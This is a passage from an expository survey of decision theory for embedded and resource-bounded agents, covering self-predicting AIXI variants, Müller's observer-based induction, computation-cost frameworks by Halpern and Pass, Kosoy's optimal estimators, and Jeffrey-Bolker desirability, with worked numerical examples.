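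### Predicting one's own actions

Being on its own list of hypotheses doesn't give AIXI credences about what it will do, because it still treats its actions as inputs that it supplies from outside. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an alternative, using Solomonoff's method on the whole series of actions and percepts. The agent can then learn to predict itself if it has a reflective oracle, but without an oracle its actions are still too complicated for any of its hypotheses.

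Wyeth's agent plans only its present action and predicts its later ones. This helps when something might interfere with them. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in one room can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering the room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions would learn from experience that it misbehaves there.

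But an agent can also distrust itself for no good reason. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water, it may never jump in, and so never discover that it would have swum.

Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100, and the agent has a credence of 0.85 that it would swim. For the robot, suppose the room is worth 10 if the robot behaves properly and −20 if it misbehaves, which it would do 60% of the time. Staying put is worth 0 in both cases.

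| Case | Value of going, if the agent predicts its next action | Value of going, if it assumes it will choose its next action |
|---|---|---|
| Island | −6.5 | 10 |
| Radioactive room | −8 | 10 |

Predicting is right for the room but wrong for the island. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off is inherent. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent nearly certain to follow its own decision rule will choose nearly as well as possible, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

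Meulemans and colleagues develop joint prediction into a general theory. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's prediction for a history h of actions and percepts is a weighted average over universes λ:

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) × λ(h)

The agent updates the weights w after each percept and after each of its own actions. One can extract a self-model from ρ, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given an action. An agent that makes an "embedded best response" ignores the self-model when it chooses and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward according to the environment model.

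This agent treats its actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against another agent that may be a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the other two outcomes.

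| Its action | Credence that the other cooperates, given this action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The agent cooperates. If it had treated the other agent's choice as independent of its own, with a credence of 0.5 in cooperation and 0.5 in defection, cooperating would have had an expected utility of 1, and defecting 2. In general, it cooperates if its credence that the two choices will match is above 3/4.

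Giving shorter descriptions more weight makes such matches likely. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent and 1,000 bits to describe its opponent separately. If they are copies, a program for the whole universe can describe the agent once and add, say, 20 bits to use the description again. That universe gets a weight of about 2^(−1,020), whereas multiplying separate weights for the agent and opponent would give it 2^(−2,000). Meulemans and colleagues prove that weighting by length ties beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment in this way for any universal machine. However large a factor one chooses, some universes get at least that many times the weight that separate beliefs would give them.

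Wyeth points out that, with a reflective oracle, predicting actions and percepts jointly gives the same probabilities as predicting them separately, up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore learn about its copies from experience. But a large constant can make a big difference in a single game, where the agent most needs to know about its copies.

### What the theorems about embedded agents require

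The main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues is that the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, approach those of the true universe with probability 1. It has two conditions:

- *A grain of truth.* There is some constant C above 0 such that ρ gives every finite history at least C times its true probability.
- *A grain of uncertainty.* The agent gives every finite history a probability above 0, so it never has to divide by zero when it considers an action it won't take.

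The grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose behavior depends on its weights. A reflective oracle makes it possible to satisfy the condition. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over all programs that can query that same predictor's probabilities. They prove that one exists for any suitable set of starting weights, but it isn't clear whether there is only one.

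| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Its oracle answers questions about | any machine that uses the oracle | the predictor's own probabilities |
| Programs that never produce an answer | get an arbitrary one | count for nothing |
| Starting weights of different agents | may differ | must be the same |
| How far ahead agents can plan | without limit | a limited number of steps at a time |

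When several such agents play a repeated game, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, which are nearly accurate about what happens but may be badly wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. In more general environments, where an agent also has to learn what rewards its actions bring, it might believe that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic. Because it never makes such a change, it never sees evidence that would correct the belief.

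An agent that always takes the $5 bill because it expects nothing from the $10 bill could therefore satisfy both conditions. Its credence that it will take the $10 bill would be tiny but not zero, so the division would be defined, but the resulting estimate could stay wrong forever. Wyeth mentions a similar worry about actions whose probabilities fall close to zero and leaves it as an open problem. The agents of Oesterheld and his co-authors avoid this mistake by testing promising options, but these theorems don't require agents to do that.

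Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and predict everything after that can also get stuck. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never learns to act as well as an agent that plans without limit. This is a more general form of the island problem. They avoid the problem by letting the agent plan further and further ahead. But such an agent assumes it will control more and more of its later actions, so it no longer has the robot's reason to stay out of the radioactive room.

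Treating actions as evidence also has drawbacks. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a blackmailer writes to an agent about a possible scandal. An agent that uses embedded best responses and understands the scheme will pay, because it still relies on conditional probabilities after the message arrives. Meulemans and colleagues chose this decision rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that the rule is right for cases like this blackmail.

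### Starting from the observer's own state

These agents all begin with hypotheses about a world and look for themselves in it. Müller reverses the order and begins with the observer. In his example, a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it on a computer, and wants to know whether they will wake up in the simulation. A complete physical description of the hospital and the computer isn't enough to answer this. Neither is asking the simulated person, who will remember being the patient either way.

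Müller proposes that such questions always have an answer, and bases it on two postulates:

1. An observer at a given moment is nothing more than a "self state", an abstract pattern of information. Everything one can infer about the observer's past or future depends only on this pattern. (It isn't a state in Savage's sense, since it describes the observer and not the world.)
2. The observer will next be in some other self state, and how likely each one is depends on what a universal method of induction would predict from the present one.

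In Müller's simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, and each step adds one bit. An observer in state 0110 will next be in 01100 or 01101, with the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the next bit. Solomonoff used these probabilities as the credences of someone watching the world, while Müller takes them to be the observer's actual chances.

An external world then appears as an approximation. Müller proves that, for any computable process μ, the observer's chances will converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). For a process with a 10-bit program, this probability is at least 1/1,024. Once the chances are close, the observer can make predictions as if it lived in a world that runs μ. This minimum probability is higher for simpler worlds, which would help to explain why observers find simple laws of nature.

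This also affects the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are random clumps of matter that happen to match a human brain, including false memories. Some cosmological theories imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains. If an observer should consider itself equally likely to be any brain that matches its own, it should expect its surroundings to dissolve into chaos at any moment. On Müller's view, the number of copies is irrelevant. The observer's self state contains many regularities remembered from a stable planet, and by induction, they will probably continue.

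Stranger results concern simulated agents. Suppose someone runs a simulated world and watches one of its inhabitants, Charlie, whose self state contains a great deal of information about that world. If they put a giant pink rabbit beside her house, the Charlie on the screen will certainly see it. But nothing in her self state made a rabbit likely, so Charlie herself will probably go on experiencing a world without one. By the same reasoning, switching off the simulation doesn't end her experience.

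Müller's proposal addresses self-reference directly, since it starts only from the observer's own state. But the second postulate assumes that induction works instead of explaining why. Also, no one else can check what Charlie experiences once she and her image have separated. Müller acknowledges that the simplest version unrealistically gives every observer a perfect record of its past, and is working on one that allows forgetting.

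The theory also gives the patient less guidance than it seems to. Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. But for any particular string, 0 is the likely next bit on some universal machine and 1 is on another. The firm results are therefore mostly about the long run, and are little help to a patient who wants to know what will happen next.

### How much of the standard theory this replaces

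Description length partly replaces the free choice of starting credences and leaves most of the standard theory unchanged. The weights are still probabilities, and the agent still conditionalizes and takes averages. One exception is that the credences can add up to less than 1, but this is easy to repair. Solomonoff's predictor might give a probability of 0.4 to the next bit being 0 and 0.4 to its being 1, with the missing 0.2 representing programs that never print another bit. If the agent were sure that another bit was coming, these credences would leave it open to a Dutch book. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating the missing probability as a credence that the universe, including the agent, comes to an end, so that the credences add up to 1 as the axioms require.

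The weights also depend on the machine. If one machine can imitate another with a 100-bit program, switching machines changes any hypothesis's length by a limited amount, but a 100-bit change can alter its weight by a factor of about 10^30. In the long run this does little harm, because it adds at most 100 bits to the limit on the predictor's total excess surprise. It matters much more for a single choice. Suppose an agent may pull one of two levers once. A 10-bit hypothesis implies that only the left lever pays, and a 13-bit hypothesis implies that only the right one does. The agent prefers the left lever by odds of 8 to 1. On a machine that swaps these lengths, it prefers the right lever by the same odds. Demski's random process for building theories depended similarly on the choice of language.

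For mathematical statements, the method reintroduces logical omniscience. A short program prints the digits of π, so Solomonoff's predictor soon becomes nearly certain of each next digit. If the program is 200 bits long, the predictor's total surprise is at most 200 bits. Giving the correct digit a credence of 0.1 adds about 3.3 bits, so this can happen at most 60 times. The predictor can do better than 0.1 because, unlike a real agent, it has no limit on running time.

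Finally, length of description doesn't provide any utilities. AIXI receives its rewards as part of its percepts, Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a table of utilities, and Müller's observers don't choose anything. Better predictions would only have made Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent more confident that its delusion box worked. An agent considering whether to replace its utility function can use these weights to estimate what it would do afterward, but it still has to decide which of the two functions to use to evaluate the result.

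## Counting the cost of computation in a decision

A short program can take a very long time to run, so the length of a hypothesis is a poor guide to the effort of using it. I. J. Good, who proposed dynamic probability, treated that effort as part of the decision. He distinguished two principles, which he later named type I and type II rationality. A type I agent maximizes expected utility, while a type II agent maximizes expected utility minus the cost of thinking. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the idea to Good and to the economist Herbert Simon. Later economists counted other costs too. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), Roy Radner included observation, memory, communication and delay as well as computation.

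Subtracting a penalty for computation from the standard formula isn't enough. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or work out which is better, at a penalty of 1, and then turn that way. Turning left is in fact worth 8 and turning right 4, and both values follow from what the agent already knows.

| | Left | Right | Work it out, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically omniscient agent | 8 | 4 | 7 |
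| Agent that can't yet tell which is which | 6 | 6 | 7 |

An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the point, about the first row, that an agent that already has the right expected utilities only loses by stopping to calculate them. Thinking is worth the lost utility only if the agent's credences allow uncertainty about facts it hasn't worked out, so a theory that subtracts utility for thinking also has to give up logical omniscience.

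### Choosing a program instead of an act

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, do both. Their agent chooses a program M, which receives an input t and produces an act. The expected utility of the program is

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where the sum covers all states s and inputs t. O is the act that the program outputs, and C is its complexity on that input, which the utility function u takes into account. Complexity can be running time, memory, the size of the program, or even how hard the program is to think of.

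Like Hacking's "personally possible" worlds, the states can include mathematical falsehoods. In one state 91 might be prime, and in another a program might finish sooner than it really would. Without such states, the agent's best choice under the theory, for any particular number, would be to run the program that immediately prints the right answer.

Suppose the agent is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and passing 1. Running a test that always gives the right answer subtracts 12 from the payoff, while guessing or passing subtracts a negligible amount. Let p be the agent's credence in the answer it thinks more likely.

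| Program | Expected payoff | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess the likelier answer | 10p − 10(1 − p) | 0 | 20p − 10 |

Passing beats testing by 3, although testing would be the best choice if computation cost nothing. Guessing beats passing when 20p − 10 is more than 1, which means p is above 0.55. Testing would beat passing if it cost less than 9, and it would beat guessing if it cost less than 20(1 − p), which is 2 for an agent with a credence of 0.9.

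Passing is the best choice less often than one might expect. Only about one in 27 of the numbers below 2^40 is prime, so an agent given one of them at random can say "not prime" without any calculation and expect about 9.25. Halpern and Pass (2014) give a similar example in *Algorithmic Rationality*, where a player gets a random odd number of n bits. A right answer wins 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and giving up earns 1. They suggest most people would give up once n is large. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 bits, the chance that the number is prime is below 1 in 1,002, so guessing "composite" has a higher expected payoff than giving up.

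The agent may also be unsure how long a program will take. In the formal version of their example, Halpern and Pass give a right answer a utility of 10 and passing a utility of 1, and subtract 10 if the program takes more than 2^20 steps (about a million). If the agent has a credence of 2/3 that a reliable test will finish in time, running it to the end has an expected utility of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.67. Running the same test but passing if it hasn't finished just before the deadline has an expected utility of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7.

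The framework also assigns a value to information that only makes a calculation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and the combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits leaves the agent's credence in each possible secret at 0.001, so the obvious calculation gives the digits no value. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. If opening the safe is worth 10 and the agent can make only a million attempts, the digits raise its expected utility from about 0.00001 to 10.

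Penalizing computation can remove results that game theorists rely on, such as the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors where both players choose at random. In Halpern and Pass's version, the penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for a program that randomizes. Against any opponent, some single move does at least as well on average as any mixture, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player will randomize. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them could do better by switching moves, so the game has no equilibrium. Equilibria do exist under certain conditions, such as when there is no penalty for randomizing.

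The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because a suitable cost function can make almost any behavior optimal, including never thinking at all. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the framework restricts behavior very little without particular assumptions about costs. Their explanations of human behavior therefore depend on how well independent evidence supports those assumptions.

### Estimates that no fast program can improve on

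An agent that guesses needs a credence it can reach without finishing the calculation. Halpern and Pass don't say which such credences are good, but Kosoy (2016) proposes a standard in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. In Kosoy's example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is bad at mental arithmetic offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it raises the probability that it is prime to about 0.24, so betting on prime looks favorable. The bet would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

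One lost bet doesn't show that 0.24 was a bad estimate. Kosoy evaluates a method of estimation by its average error over many questions, in comparison with other fast methods:

- For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
- An estimator P is a program that outputs a number for each question, in time polynomial in k.
- Its error at size k is the average of (P(x) − f(x))², which is a Brier score.
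- P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q, P's error is at most Q's error plus some ε(k) that shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every d.

The traders that test a logical inductor work under a similar time limit, but here the rivals make estimates instead of bets.

One of Kosoy's results concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For some of them, the input has a "hard-core" bit, which no fast program can predict from the output noticeably better than a coin toss. If no two inputs share an output, the output determines this bit, so the standard axioms require a credence of 0 or 1. Kosoy proves that always answering 1/2, which has an average squared error of 0.25, is optimal among fast programs. Suppose another fast program kept achieving an error of 0.24 as the inputs grew longer. Guessing the bit at random, with that program's estimates as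 the probabilities, would be wrong at most √0.24, or about 49%, of the time. That is noticeably better than a coin toss, which contradicts the definition of a hard-core bit.

This justifies a credence of 1/2 better than ignorance alone does, because it shows that no calculation the agent had the resources to run would have helped. It assumes that one-way functions exist, as much of cryptography does.

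Optimal estimators also behave like probabilities in that they are calibrated, under some technical conditions. Among questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, the share whose answer is yes lies in that range to within √(ε/α), where α is the share of all questions with such estimates and ε is a small error term. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 when α is 0.25 and 0.1 when α is 0.01.

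However, the standard fails for some questions where 1/2 seems just as reasonable. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the binary digit of π at position 2^k is 1. At every size, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 has no error. An optimal estimator's error can exceed each of theirs by only a negligible amount, so it must be negligible too. If no fast program can calculate these digits almost perfectly, no optimal estimator exists. A logical inductor can still settle near 1/2 on such digits.

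Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under a looser limit on ε when a fast program can generate sample questions along with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on the samples, picks the one with the smallest squared error, and runs it on the real question.

The definition limits how long a method may run but doesn't penalize the time it uses within that limit. A method that takes k^100 steps for questions of size k counts as fast, although it would take 10^100 steps for questions of size 10. An agent that loses utility with each step would still need something like Halpern and Pass's utility function to decide whether an optimal estimate is worth computing.

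### Knowing when to stop

Many agents think in steps and can act at any point. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's rule that an agent should compute only until the cost of computing outweighs the expected improvement in the decision.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent guesses a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and loses utility for each signal it reads. Suppose a correct guess adds 1 to its utility, each signal is correct with probability 0.8, and reading a signal subtracts 0.03.

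| Signals read | Chance of guessing right | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.09 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.15 | 0.792 |

An agent that has to fix the number of signals in advance should read three and ignore the rest. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. But an agent that considers only the next signal would stop after one, because a second signal can only confirm the first or produce a tie, so it never improves the guess. To see that three signals are better than one, the agent has to think further ahead, which also takes computation.

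Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, studies agents that can't look all the way ahead, with chess as a main example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, so two ideal players would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. A real player follows each line for a few moves and then cuts it off. Hammond assigns each cut-off point a number that estimates the result of a complete analysis from there. The player can then work backward from those numbers as if they were the utilities of final outcomes.

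Suppose a player counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and looks ahead only one move and one reply. Move A leads to a position that the player evaluates at 0.6. Move B leads to a position valued at 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.55, so A looks better. Now suppose the player thinks that a closer look would change A's evaluation to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. After looking, the player would choose A in the first case and B in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725. Looking closer is therefore worth up to 0.725 − 0.6 = 0.125.

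Hammond shows that earlier arguments for maximizing expected utility carry over to these truncated trees. The trees can also be "enlivened", growing in ways the agent couldn't have modeled, as when Circe tells Odysseus about the Sirens. The result therefore covers agents that don't know all their future options. Many theories of unawareness handle such agents only by assuming a complete list of possibilities. But the result concerns how an agent uses its evaluations, and an agent with terrible evaluations can satisfy it. Hammond also thinks that "satisficing", Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough, applies better to choosing a model than to choosing an act within one. That is plausible for chess, where choosing how far to look ahead means choosing a model, but it leaves the agent with another decision to make.

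Recent work on AI systems that use tools or learn from examples adds other kinds of cost and benefit. In *Cognitive Friction*, the cost of a query rises with network congestion and delay, so it can change while the agent is deliberating. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) considers adding a new family of hypotheses at a cost. The benefits of the addition are spread over all the remaining rounds, so an agent should accept a higher cost early on than near the end. The paper also cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared computation budget among questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

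### The regress of thinking about thinking

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the resulting regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount, but a fuller description includes ways of deliberating first, a still fuller one includes ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on without end. If each level of deliberation uses up 1 unit of value and the best decision gains only 10, ten levels use up the whole gain before the person has saved anything. Savage suspected a paradox here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls the challenges of avoiding it "formidable".

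One reply is to fix a class of programs and compare them as wholes. Any time a program spends deciding how long to think is part of its running time, so C already includes it. Each program has a single expected utility, however many levels of deliberation it contains. Halpern and Pass take this approach and don't count the difficulty of finding the best program, which they consider appropriate when players have enough experience to know how all the programs behave. One can also add the difficulty of finding a program to its complexity, but the agent then needs to know that difficulty before it searches.

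This reply shows that the regress doesn't make the standard incoherent. A program can be the best in its class even if nobody knows it is, just as an act can have the highest expected utility without anyone calculating it. But the reply gives little help to an agent that faces an unfamiliar problem and has to start without any experience of the programs.

A second reply is to evaluate the choice of a designer who selects the program before the agent runs it. Russell and Devika Subramanian called a program "bounded optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The agent doesn't have to justify its stopping rule by further thought, because it just runs the program it was given. The designer's effort counts separately and can be spread over many decisions. If finding a better program uses up 1,000 units of utility and the program gains 0.5 units per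 decision, the gains make up for the search after 2,000 decisions.

In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) derives a rule that penalizes the result of deliberation instead of the process. The agent starts with default probabilities for its acts and loses a fixed amount of utility for each bit of information needed to move away from them. Suppose two acts are worth 10 and 9, the default is a fair coin toss, and the penalty is 1 per bit. Always choosing the better act takes a full bit and leaves 9, while tossing the coin incurs no penalty and yields 9.5. The agent does best by choosing the better act two thirds of the time, which yields about 9.67 on average and incurs a penalty of about 0.08, leaving about 9.6.

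The rule is easy to state and requires no list of programs, but the number of bits is a poor measure of mathematical effort. Going from even odds to certainty about whether a number is prime counts as one bit for both a two-digit number and a 2,000-digit one.

In other replies, such as the one the philosopher Jon Elster proposed, the agent satisfices: it stops at some level and accepts whatever is good enough. Thorstad objects that acting without more thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. The agent must also decide what counts as good enough and in what order to examine the options, and it may need to deliberate about both. Thorstad is equally doubtful of models that follow the regress through infinitely many levels to a limit, because these models describe problems that look nothing like those that limited agents face.

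Thorstad proposes evaluating each level separately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their habit of trusting quick answers may be a good one, since checking everything would take too much effort. If the rationality of a habit carried over to its results, their answer would then be rational too. Thorstad instead says that they reasoned badly about the ball, even if they were right not to put more effort into checking. This is convincing, and it implies that some mistakes are still bad reasoning even when they result from a good rule for when to stop thinking.

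The designer reply works less well for an agent that rewrites itself, because that agent is its own designer and has to do the search itself. If it expects to make only 500 more decisions, the better program in the example above will gain it 250, so the agent shouldn't spend 1,000 looking for it. But before the search, the agent has only an estimate of the gain. Improving that estimate also takes computation, so at some point the agent has to act on an estimate it hasn't checked.

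## Valuing propositions instead of outcomes

An agent that has to act on unchecked estimates never scores complete outcomes, but it can estimate how good things would be if a particular claim were true. Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on such estimates in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms soon afterward. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the agent assigns both credences and values to propositions. These include "It will rain", "I will press the button" and "my credence in rain is 0.4", so the agent treats claims about its own acts and beliefs the same way as claims about the weather.

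### Calculating desirability

To calculate a proposition's desirability, the value the agent expects if it is true, one divides the proposition into the ways it could be true and averages their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each way is given the proposition:

des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) × des(Aᵢ)

Suppose an agent may change how it makes decisions, and let N be the proposition "I adopt the new decision procedure".

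| Case | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| N, and the new procedure works | 0.4 | 5 |
| N, and the new procedure fails | 0.1 | −10 |
| Not N, and the old procedure works | 0.4 | 0 |
| Not N, and the old procedure fails | 0.1 | −10 |

Given N, the new procedure works with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so des(N) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. Since des(not N) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2, the agent prefers adopting the procedure.

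If the agent's credence in N rose from 0.5 to 0.9, des(N) would still be 2, provided the new procedure's chance of working, given N, stayed at 0.8. Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later account of the theory, treats this stability as part of what makes something a decision. While an agent deliberates, its credences in its acts change, and its other credences change only as a result.

The framework has no equivalent of Savage's outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get a cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. Bolker's axioms assume that one can always divide a proposition further in this way, so every desirability depends on beliefs as well as wants.

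The rule that an agent should perform the most desirable act is controversial. Jeffrey gives a numerical example based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose 30% of people have the bad version of the gene. Of these, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer, while 50% of everyone else smoke and 1% get cancer. The chance of cancer is then 9.3% for a smoker who continues and 2.5% for one who quits. If smoking adds 5 to desirability and cancer subtracts 100, continuing is 1.8 less desirable than quitting. But if the smoker knew which version they had, continuing would be 5 more desirable than quitting, whichever version it was.

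Jeffrey answers that such a smoker is only finding out what the gene has already committed them to, not really deciding. Broome thinks cases like this may count against the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of how good things are. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) similarly separates the framework from the rule for choosing. One can keep Jeffrey's propositions and still judge acts by what they cause. This is a fair defense, but it means the framework alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

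### Why preferences don't fix the credences

In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences fit exactly one probability function, but in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework they usually fit many. Here is the same example with a second set of numbers beside the first.

| Proposition | First credence | First desirability | Second credence | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, and it works | 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 |
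| N, and it fails | 0.1 | −10 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Not N, and it works | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Not N, and it fails | 0.1 | −10 | 0.2 | −5 |
| N | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Not N | 0.5 | −2 | 0.6 | −1.67 |

The second set multiplies each proposition's credence by 1 − des/10 and divides its desirability by the same factor. Both sets therefore rank all the propositions in the same order, including any formed from these with "or". One cannot tell from the agent's preferences between propositions whether it is 80% sure that the new procedure would work if adopted, as in the first set, or only 50% sure, as in the second.

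Savage could separate these cases by offering the same prize on different events. An agent that would rather win 1.00 if the procedure works than if it fails must think success more likely. Jeffrey's theory allows only combinations that the agent believes could occur, with the probabilities the agent already assigns them.

The agent's preferences still reveal something about its credences. As Broome explains, if two incompatible propositions are equally desirable, one can join each to the same third proposition that isn't equally desirable. The agent is indifferent between the results exactly when the first two are equally likely. In the table, the two kinds of failure are equally likely in both sets. The preferences leave open how the likelihoods of propositions that differ in desirability compare. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability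 functions on Bolker's infinite set of propositions are identical if they rank every pair the same way. Rival probability functions must therefore rank at least one pair differently. In the example, N and not N are equally likely in the first set, but not N is more likely in the second.

Herrmann and colleagues mention two ways to get a unique probability function: asking the agent which propositions it finds more likely, or allowing desirabilities with no upper or lower limit. A case with a desirability of 20 would rule out the second set of numbers, because the case's credence would be multiplied by −1 and become negative. Without one of these additions, a later self that knows only the agent's preferences can't work out how confident the agent was in the new procedure.

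### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue that a theory of an agent that sees itself as part of nature should meet two conditions:

- *Richness.* It includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself.
- *Austerity.* It includes only events the agent thinks are possible.

They think Savage's theory fails both. The cook in Savage's example has no credence in "I break the egg into the bowl", because that is an act, but must rank every function from states to outcomes. The cook's table has two states and six different outcomes, so the cook must rank 36 of these functions, which Savage also calls acts. One of them produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good.

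The Jeffrey-Bolker framework requires only that the agent can combine its propositions with "and", "or" and "not", leaving out contradictions. The four cases in the first table produce just 15 propositions, each of which the agent thinks could be true. An agent can also include propositions about its own acts and credences and treat them like any others.

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that Savage's theory can also be rich if a "state" can be anything that, combined with an act, determines a consequence. This is right, and Aumann's model of games did something similar. But defining states this way makes austerity harder to achieve. If the state specifies that the cook throws the egg away, the act of breaking the egg into the bowl still needs a consequence in that state. The same commenter objected that Jeffrey and Bolker require more of the agent, because the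 agent has to supply a structured set of propositions as well as a ranking.

Another objection was that an event with probability 0 may still be possible. For example, a constant of nature might be equally likely to take any value in some range, so that each exact value has probability 0. In Bolker's version, every proposition except a contradiction has a positive probability, so the agent cannot consider whether the constant has a particular exact value. This seems a small loss, since the agent can still consider whether the constant lies in some narrow interval.

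Austerity is a more serious limitation in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that is sure it will take the $5 bill can no longer compare this with taking the $10 bill. Herrmann and colleagues regard limits on such comparisons as an advantage. In their example, someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and sees afterward what both contained. Thinking "I should have entered room B" helps with the next choice, even if it describes nothing that could have happened. That explanation works for a series of similar choices, but it doesn't help an agent that is about to take the $5 bill and will choose only once.

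The longest exchange concerned the word "today". On each of seven days, a woman chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100. On the first day, the money is equally likely to be in either. On each later day, it is in the envelope she didn't choose the day before. She forgets every choice and can't choose at random, so she chooses the same envelope each time. If her credence that today's money is in envelope 1 is 0.5, she expects $350 from always choosing envelope 1, but she will win at most $100. If her credence is lower, she will choose envelope 2, and the money will usually be in envelope 1. The commenter concluded that she can't have a coherent credence in "today's money is in envelope 1" and that it isn't a proper proposition.

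Herrmann and colleagues answered that richness requires a place only for credences the agent actually has, and that "today" needs a precise definition. Jeffrey's formula suggests a further reply, because it uses credences given each act. Suppose the woman thinks today is equally likely to be any of the seven days. If she chooses envelope 1, the money is there only if this is the first day and she is lucky, which has probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. The same is true of envelope 2. Either choice is worth about $7.14 today, or $50 over the week, which is correct. These conditional credences stay the same as she makes up her mind, even though her unconditional credence changes. The case is therefore less damaging to the framework than it looked, although philosophers disagree about how to assign credences to "today is the first day".

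### Do agents need utilities for whole worlds?

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the framework to argue against a view called "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical worlds, its utility function assigns each world a number, and a program can compute that number to any desired precision.

People care about things like beauty, which don't appear in a list of particle positions, so a utility function over physical worlds would have to include a way of detecting beauty from the particles. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, propositions can be about tables just as well as quarks, and the agent needn't have a complete world in mind.

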